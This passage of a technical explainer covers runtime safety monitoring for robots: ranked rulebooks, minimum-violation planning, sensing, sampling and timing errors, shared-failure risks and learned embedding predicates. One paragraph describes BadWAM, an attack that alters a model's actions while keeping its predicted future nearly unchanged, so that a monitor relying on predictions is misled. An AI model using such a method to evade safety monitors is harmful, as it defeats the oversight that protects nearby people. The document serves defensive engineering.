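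Ranking prevents this. If the distance rule comes first, no number of lower rules can make the robot break it. This guarantee is as strong as it would be if the distance rule were the only one, and it still requires the filter to have a persistently safe set for that rule and a solver that finds the true minimum. Lower rules have a weaker guarantee, that the robot breaks them no more than the higher rules make necessary.

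Strict ranking can produce absurd results when the conflict is small. If the person stood 1.49 metres away, the robot would stop 1 centimetre short of clearing the doorway, even if the doorway were a fire exit. An engineer could soften this by splitting the distance rule in two, ranking a shorter minimum distance above the doorway rule and the full half metre below it.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) develops a more flexible ranking for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it. For an STL rule, the violation can be the size of the robustness when it is negative, and 0 otherwise. Some rules have higher priority than others, but two rules may also have equal priority or no order between them.

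*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) counts outcome x as at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less. Suppose the robot could also go around the person by crossing a wet floor, and the rulebook does not rank the wet-floor rule against the doorway rule. Then neither waiting in the doorway nor crossing the wet floor is better, so someone has to choose between them in advance or leave the choice to a person on the spot.

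Minimum-violation planning searches for the best plan under such an order. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) applies it to ordered LTL rules, with the example of a car for which avoiding a collision ranks above staying in its lane. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to STL rules in a strict order. Its example is a car that can pass a broken-down vehicle only by leaving its lane.

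The planner packs all the violations into one number, so that an ordinary solver can handle the ranking. It rounds each violation and shifts the more important ones to higher binary digits. The same idea works in decimal. If the doorway robot's violations are in whole centimetres below 100, the score can be

100 × distance violation + doorway violation

Stopping at 0.70 metres scores 30, going on to 0.73 metres scores 327, and clearing the doorway scores 3,000. This simple method may miss violations smaller than the rounding step. If the program rounds to the nearest centimetre, it counts a 4-millimetre breach of the distance rule as zero.

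A robot may stay in the way after missing a deadline, even when it could move. Suppose the doorway rule failed at second 10 and the person in front of the robot walks away at second 12. Ordinary robustness cannot improve after the deadline, so a program that only minimises violations might leave the robot where it is. The 2026 planner measures violations in both space and time. If lateness counts, clearing the doorway at second 13 is better than at second 60. An engineer can get a similar effect by adding a lower-ranked rule with a later deadline.

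## What the monitor can measure: perception, sampling and delay

A rule can be correctly written and correctly ranked and still protect nobody, because the monitor checks it against measurements, and those can be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that exact checking of a temporal-logic formula does not guarantee that its predicates match the scene. Take the predicate "a person is within 1.5 metres", or d < 1.5. On a robot with a camera, four steps lead to its truth value:

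- Detection: a neural network finds a person in the image.
- Position: a program estimates where the person is and computes the distance d.
- Timestamp: a clock records when the camera took the image.
- Comparison: the monitor compares d with 1.5.

Suppose a person is really 1.4 metres away. Each row below contains a single error.

| Step | Error | Distance used | "Within 1.5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
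| – | None | 1.40 m | True |
| Detection | The network misses the person, and the software fills in its maximum range | 10 m | False |
| Position | The depth reading is 0.15 m too long | 1.55 m | False |
| Position | The depth reading comes from the wall behind the person | 3.20 m | False |
| Timestamp | The software treats an image from 0.3 s ago as current, while the gap closes at 1 m/s | 1.70 m | False |
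| Comparison | The program measures from the camera, 0.2 m behind the front bumper | 1.60 m | False |

After any of these errors, the slow-down rule is not triggered, so the monitor reports that the robot followed the rule no matter how fast it was moving. The opposite errors make the robot slow down when nobody is there.

### Errors that a margin absorbs

Suppose the rule requires the robot to stay at least 1.5 metres from a person, and the position estimate is never more than 0.2 metres out. A reading of 1.8 metres leaves a margin of 0.3 metres, which is larger than the maximum error, so the person is at least 1.6 metres away and the rule is satisfied. If the reading is 1.6 metres, the person may be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8 metres away, so the monitor should report "unknown".

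An earlier reading can sometimes help determine whether the predicate is true. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that uses engineers' assumptions about the system to reach more precise verdicts from imprecise inputs. For example, engineers might assume that the distance changes by at most 0.1 metres between readings. If the reading before the 1.6 was 1.9, the person was then at least 1.7 metres away and is now at least 1.6 metres away, so the predicate is false. If the new reading had been 1.3, no true distance would fit both readings, and the monitor could report that the sensor or one of the assumptions was wrong.

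A missed person is different because the error has no useful limit. The missed person produces the largest margin in the table, 8.5 metres, so raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 or even 5 metres would not change the verdict. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) calls this a "silent failure", in which the system is still running and confident but acts on an invalid state.

More images help only if the network misses people at random. If it missed someone in one image out of 100, independently each time, it would miss the same person in five images in a row only once in 10 billion. But if it misses somebody kneeling behind a trolley, it will probably do so in all five images, for the same reason.

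The software can at least avoid treating "no detection" as a large distance. If the network stops detecting someone, the software can store the person's last known position and assume that they have been walking towards the robot ever since. This doesn't help with a person the network never detected, and a conformal margin doesn't either if the calibration runs record errors only for people the network detected.

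### Between two readings

A rule can hold at every reading and fail in between. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1.5 metres from a person, the gap changes by at most 1 metre per second, and a reading arrives every 0.1 seconds. If two successive readings are both 1.52 metres, the gap could have shrunk to 1.47 metres and grown back between them.

For successive readings d₁ and d₂, the smallest distance possible in between is

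(d₁ + d₂ − 0.1) / 2

A program that examines the run afterwards can therefore confirm that the rule held if every reading is at least 1.55 metres. A monitor that has to act at once doesn't yet have the next reading, and the gap may shrink by the full 0.1 metres before it arrives, so the corrected threshold is 1.6 metres.

This calculation uses the speed at which the gap closes, which can be much higher than the robot's own speed. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second and the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 0.26 metres unseen, and the threshold becomes 1.76 metres.

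The two thresholds in the slow-down rule need corrections in opposite directions. The condition d < 1.5 creates an obligation, so the monitor should count it as true whenever it might be true, which raises the threshold to 1.6. The condition v ≤ 0.25 fulfils the obligation, so the monitor should count it as true only when it is certainly true. If the robot can gain 0.1 metres per second before the next reading, the speed limit must fall to 0.15. Adding 0.1 to both thresholds would raise the speed limit instead, making the speed condition less safe.

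Readings need not come at a fixed rate. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) describes an STL monitor that decides after each reading when to take the next. Between readings, it tracks every state the system could be in and the progress through the rule for each one. A new reading removes the states that do not fit it. If the only person nearby is 5 metres away and the gap closes at no more than 1 metre per second, the monitor can wait up to 3.5 seconds. That wait would be too long in a corridor with side doors, where somebody else could step out much closer.

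*Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) avoids gaps between samples by using bounds on the state at every instant. The method reports whether a formula is true, false or unknown at each moment. The bounds come from a model of the system, so the method works better for a robot's motion than for a person's.

### Late messages and disagreeing clocks

A distance measurement is already out of date when it reaches the monitor, because the camera, the network and the message all take time. The allowances for these delays are added together.

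| Source of error | Gap closing at 1 m/s | Gap closing at 2.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate up to 0.15 m out | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Up to 0.1 s until the next reading | 0.10 m | 0.26 m |
| Image up to 0.3 s old on arrival | 0.30 m | 0.78 m |
| Timestamp up to 0.05 s wrong | 0.05 m | 0.13 m |
| Corrected threshold | 2.10 m | 2.82 m |

At the higher speed, a more accurate depth sensor would save at most 0.15 metres, while halving the delay would save 0.39. Timestamps also let the monitor use each image's actual age, which may usually be well below 0.3 seconds, but their accuracy depends on the clocks.

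Clock errors can also change a verdict about a deadline. Suppose a person comes within 1.5 metres at 10.00 seconds and the robot becomes slow at 10.53, missing a 0.5-second deadline by 0.03 seconds. If the camera's clock is 0.05 seconds ahead of the clock on the wheels, the monitor receives the times 10.05 and 10.53 and calculates a response time of 0.48 seconds, which meets the deadline. To allow for this error, the monitor should require a response within 0.45 seconds.

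*Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) distinguishes errors in a measured value from errors in its timestamp, which come from inexact clocks and varying message delays. Most work on STL under uncertainty deals with errors in the value. The paper suggests combining methods for handling both kinds of error, and a robot needs both.

Bad timing can also make correct measurements contradict each other. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that readings from several sensors may each be plausible but not fit any single state when combined. Suppose a robot turning at 1 radian per second combines an image of a person 3 metres away with a heading measured 0.2 seconds later. Its map will place the person about 0.6 metres to one side of where they are standing, which may be enough to put them outside the robot's planned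 path on the map.

Engineers can treat timing itself as something to monitor. A table in *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) lists measurements for this purpose, such as the age of feedback, the share of dropped frames and the difference between timestamps. With a as the age of the newest image in seconds, a rulebook could include

always (a > 0.3 → eventually[0,0.5] (v ≤ 0.25))

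so that the robot slows down when its information is too old. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down, for every monitored assumption, the signal, its update rate, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. The paper also warns that monitors themselves can fail through stale information, so this rule has to run on a clock that keeps going when the camera stops.

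### When the controller and the monitor fail together

A check outside the controller does not help if both make the same mistake. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on power grids, notes that simplex architectures and shields assume that the monitor observes the true state. According to Wang and colleagues, a filter can repeat the planner's error if it uses the same corrupted camera stream, map or learned representation.

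A monitor can miss the same person as the program it checks if the two share a camera, a map or a learned representation. Glare on a shared camera can hide the person from both. With a shared map, both programs may ignore laser readings that match a known wall, so if the map is off by half a metre, they can miss a person beside the wall. If a learned representation leaves out somebody lying on the floor, a monitor that reads only that representation cannot detect them.

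A monitor that checks a model's own predictions has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues describe BadWAM, an attack on models that predict both the robot's actions and what will happen next. The attack changed the actions while leaving the predicted future almost the same, and the simulated robots failed their tasks. The experiments did not include a separate safety monitor, but they show that a harmless prediction is poor evidence that the robot will act safely.

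Adding a second detector helps much less when both detectors can fail for the same reason. Suppose each misses a person in one encounter out of 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If half of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as glare, both miss the person about once in 200. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so using separate development teams is not enough to make failures independent.

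*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have a "policy-independent" barrier, one that can act without relying on the learned policy. Mechanical limits and separately evaluated safety filters both qualify. This measure is useful but incomplete, because a filter can act without the policy and still depend on the policy's camera. For example, *RoboMonitor* (2026) presents a learned monitor that uses only the instruction and camera images, with no access to the controller. If the controller uses the same cameras, a blocked lens affects both the monitor and the controller.

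Gao and colleagues argue that every safety requirement should list the observations and resources it depends on, along with a feasible response if one fails. Wang and colleagues name testing for shared failures as an open research problem, so it remains unclear how often a robot's filter and planner fail together in practice.

### A second sensor

*Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) recommends combining sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera with a LiDAR or radar. A camera can fail in darkness while a LiDAR still works, and a single modelling error is less likely to affect both. A laser scanner can also measure the distance to the nearest object of any kind, which is easier than recognising people. A robot that slows down near any object protects people it can't identify, but it also slows down near chairs.

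Two sensors will sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide in advance how the monitor will handle it. Suppose each sensor misses one person in 100 and falsely detects a person in one of every 50 empty corridors, and that their errors are independent.

| The robot slows down if | Missed people | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports a person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Either sensor reports something | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 25 |
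| Both sensors report something | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 |

For a safety rule, it is better to count a person as present when either sensor detects one, although this doubles the false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree makes the robot miss more people than it would with one sensor. The second sensor also adds hardware, calibration and computing, and the two can easily stop being independent. For example, if they share a bracket, one knock can misalign both.

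### "The cup is about to spill"

Some conditions have no sensor, but physics often lets the monitor use other measurements instead. For example, if a round cup has a radius of 4 centimetres and the liquid is 2 centimetres below the rim, slow tilting causes a spill at about 27 degrees. If the arm accelerates sideways at 2 metres per second squared, the liquid's surface leans by about 12 degrees, which leaves about 15 degrees for tilt. The robot can measure both tilt and acceleration, so an ordinary STL predicate can limit them.

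But the robot needs an estimate of how full the cup is. If the liquid were 5 centimetres below the rim, the cup could tilt to about 51 degrees, and a filter set for the fuller cup would block many harmless movements. The calculation also ignores sloshing and does not apply to an open bag of sweets.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose defining such conditions by example. An encoder, a trained neural network, turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes usually have similar lists. The engineer supplies reference images of the condition. A predicate in Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) is then true if

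the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold. For the cup, the references could be pictures of cups tilted almost to the point of spilling.

ETL combines these predicates with "not", "and" and "until", and its robustness uses the same minima and maxima as STL's. In one example, an object must always remain ungrasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four images, the distances to the reference images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds ε, so the robot breaks the rule, with a robustness of about −0.02.

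ETL's operators, as published, have no time limits, so they cannot express "within half a second". Its monitor also has no "undecided" verdict, so a rule such as "eventually the cup is on the shelf" counts as violated from the first image until the cup gets there.

### Choosing the threshold

Kapoor and colleagues choose ε using runs in which the true answer is known for every image. One method maximises the F1 score, which is 1 when the predicate produces no misses or false alarms and falls as either increases.

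The other method uses conformal prediction to limit misses. For each calibration run, it takes the largest distance at which the condition truly held. With 40 runs and a 90% target, ε is the 37th smallest of these distances. In a new run under the same circumstances, there is at least a 90% chance that the predicate detects the condition in every image where it holds.

This guarantee puts no limit on false alarms, since a very large ε would detect everything. It also protects only against misses. That suits "the cup is about to spill", where a miss is dangerous. For "the gripper has a firm hold", the danger is a false "yes", which a generous threshold makes more likely.

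### How well ETL recognised events

| Test | F1 score with ETL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, reaching a corner | 0.85 | – |
| Simulated car, being close to an obstacle | 0.80 | – |
| Simulated arm, stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Simulated arm, sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Simulated arm, picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Recordings of real robot arms | 0.813 | 0.390 |

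For the obstacle, the monitor was correct in 96.5% of images. The car was usually far from the obstacle, so this figure is high even though 31% of the monitor's alarms were false. The monitor also missed 6% of the images in which the car was too close. The paper reports identical scores for reaching the corner while avoiding the obstacle and for reaching the corner alone. The two regions do not overlap, so any single image that shows the car in the corner also shows it outside the obstacle region, and the combined test adds no information.

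Kapoor and colleagues say that the conformal threshold makes the monitor more conservative about misses. The share of corner images detected did rise, from 83% to 93%, but the share of obstacle images detected fell slightly, from 94% to 92%, and missing an obstacle matters more. The drop does not contradict the guarantee, which concerns complete runs rather than single images, but they give no count of complete runs.

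In the test on real arms, ETL recognised the order of events correctly in four of five recorded episodes. The other method was Qwen2-VL, a 2024 vision-language model, in a version with only two billion parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger or newer models. The true answers came from the sensor that measures the gripper's opening. This was a practical way to score the monitor, but it meant the test covered conditions that a robot can already measure directly, and none of the experiments involved a spill.

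### When the meaning of a predicate is learned

An ETL margin of 0.02 is a distance between embeddings, so nobody can convert it into degrees of tilt or seconds before a spill, or compare it with a sensor's known error. The correction for sampling no longer works either, because it relied on a known maximum speed, and no law of physics limits how far an embedding can move in a tenth of a second. A change in the lighting may move the embedding further than the first drops of spilled coffee do.

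People also can no longer check the rule by reading it. From pictures of a tilted red cup on a white table, the monitor could learn to recognize tilting, red cups or that table. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the predicates are not fully interpretable and that the method works only if the encoder separates the relevant scenes. The rule's meaning can also change without anyone editing the formula. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* warns that a new camera, firmware version or room layout can invalidate earlier safety evidence. For ETL, a new encoder would also require new thresholds.

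If the robot's policy uses the same encoder, the policy and the monitor both miss whatever that encoder fails to capture. ETL only monitors the robot, whereas the learned filter against spilling sweets could change its commands.

A designer can still use a learned predicate to make a robot more cautious by joining it with "and" to a physical rule that limits tilt and acceleration for a full cup. A mistake in the learned predicate then cannot permit what the physical rule forbids, as with constraints written by a language model. This protection fails if someone relaxes the tilt limit because the learned predicate seems to work well.
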